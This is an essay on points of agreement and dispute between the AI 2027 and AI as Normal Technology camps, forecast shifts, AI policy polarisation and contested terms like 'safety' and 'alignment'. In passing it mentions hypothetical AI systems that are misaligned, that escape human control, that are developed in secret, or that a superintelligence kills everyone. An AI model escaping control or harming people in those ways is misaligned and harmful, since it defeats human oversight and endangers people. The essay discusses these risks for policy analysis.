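In April 2025 two groups published widely read accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicted decades of gradual change. That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In November they set out eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

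They made progress partly by defining their terms. They defined "strong AGI" as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people in almost every job, but faster and more cheaply. The table gives some of the main points.

| Subject | What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It would transform the world if it arrived within ten years | Whether it is likely to |
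| The next few years | In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and life will look much as it does now | How long that will last |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this says about real work |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain much more capable systems |
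| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress of this kind would be dangerous if a company kept it secret | Whether it would cause an explosion of ability or run into practical limits |

The groups also accept a substantial list of policies:

- Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should test models during and after training.
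- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal cover for their tests.
- Governments should employ people who can evaluate AI and track its progress.
- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons.
- Useful AI should spread through the economy, which would also help people learn about its risks.

The groups can both support transparency while still disagreeing on the most important question, which is how likely an uncontrollable burst of AI progress is. *AI 2027* warns that a company might set off such a burst without telling anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think one is unlikely, but they expect openness to be useful anyway.

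Beliefs shifted a little before the statement. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed it had given median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033. The later dates brought them closer to their opponents, but they attributed the change to events and a better forecasting model.

Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast already looked very doubtful by the end of 2026, more than two years before the date it covered. Their expectation that people would still do most jobs has held up so far. Because both groups had underestimated AI's ability to make discoveries, their agreement was a poor guide to how certain they should have been.

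The deeper dispute also remains. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* presents the *AI 2027* side's case against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage its risks by controlling it without aligning it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find it hard to identify a middle ground, writing that it is "hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another". Schön and Rein made a similar argument three decades earlier.

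Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, have tried to redirect this kind of debate. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), they argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way of living with it that leaves people with meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to achieve this. Almost anyone could accept those aims, but people will disagree again when they have to decide whether stability requires slowing AI development or staying ahead of rivals.

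### Camps that define themselves against each other

The politics of AI risk is hostile even though serious opponents agree on many policies. *Turning a Blind Eye*, an October 2025 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, blames negative polarisation, in which people choose positions mainly by opposing whatever the other camp supports. It describes "safetyists" who obsess over the accelerationists' super PACs, and accelerationists who fret about SB 53, which it considers a mostly harmless and in many ways good law. It argues that this polarisation rules out productive compromise, and that people who want to preserve the status quo continue to shape policy without either camp noticing.

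The history of SB 53 partly supports this. The joint statement called for outside audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, but legislators had removed or weakened both provisions two months before it appeared. People on both sides of the debate over AI's future would have liked a stronger law, but this shared preference did not save the provisions. If thoughtful accelerationists had defended them in public, legislators might have hesitated to cut or weaken them.

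But the commentary relies on examples rather than measurements, and some of the hostility has better reasons behind it. Safety advocates had reason to watch the super PACs, which went on to spend millions against a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Some people also reject compromise because of their beliefs rather than any dislike of the other side. MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, so it would reject a deal that only required better documentation from the companies building one.

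Bristow and colleagues describe how such camps can harden. When people's opinions on many issues line up with their group, they stereotype each other more easily, and fewer people remain who can explain one side to the other. Bristow and colleagues call these people "surprising validators", whose support is persuasive because it is unexpected. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment suggested that balanced information alone could divide people by their values. A familiar messenger from one's own side might help more, and the forecasters who said they would follow their peers evidently agreed.

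Shared words can make camps look closer than they are. Suppose a bill says that software for screening job applicants must be "safe" before a company sells it. A cautionary supporter might approve a program after checking whether its underlying model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. A present-harms supporter might reject the same program because it turns down qualified Black applicants more often than white ones. The two would discover their disagreement only when an official had to write the test. The executives who signed the White House accord praised safety in similar terms but expected different things to follow from it.

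Bristow and colleagues find a similar problem with "alignment", which can make a biased decision about someone's job or criminal record sound like a technical fault. The word also suggests a single set of human wishes for a machine to match. An employer and an applicant may want different things from the same hiring program, and calling it "aligned" leaves unclear whose wishes it matches.
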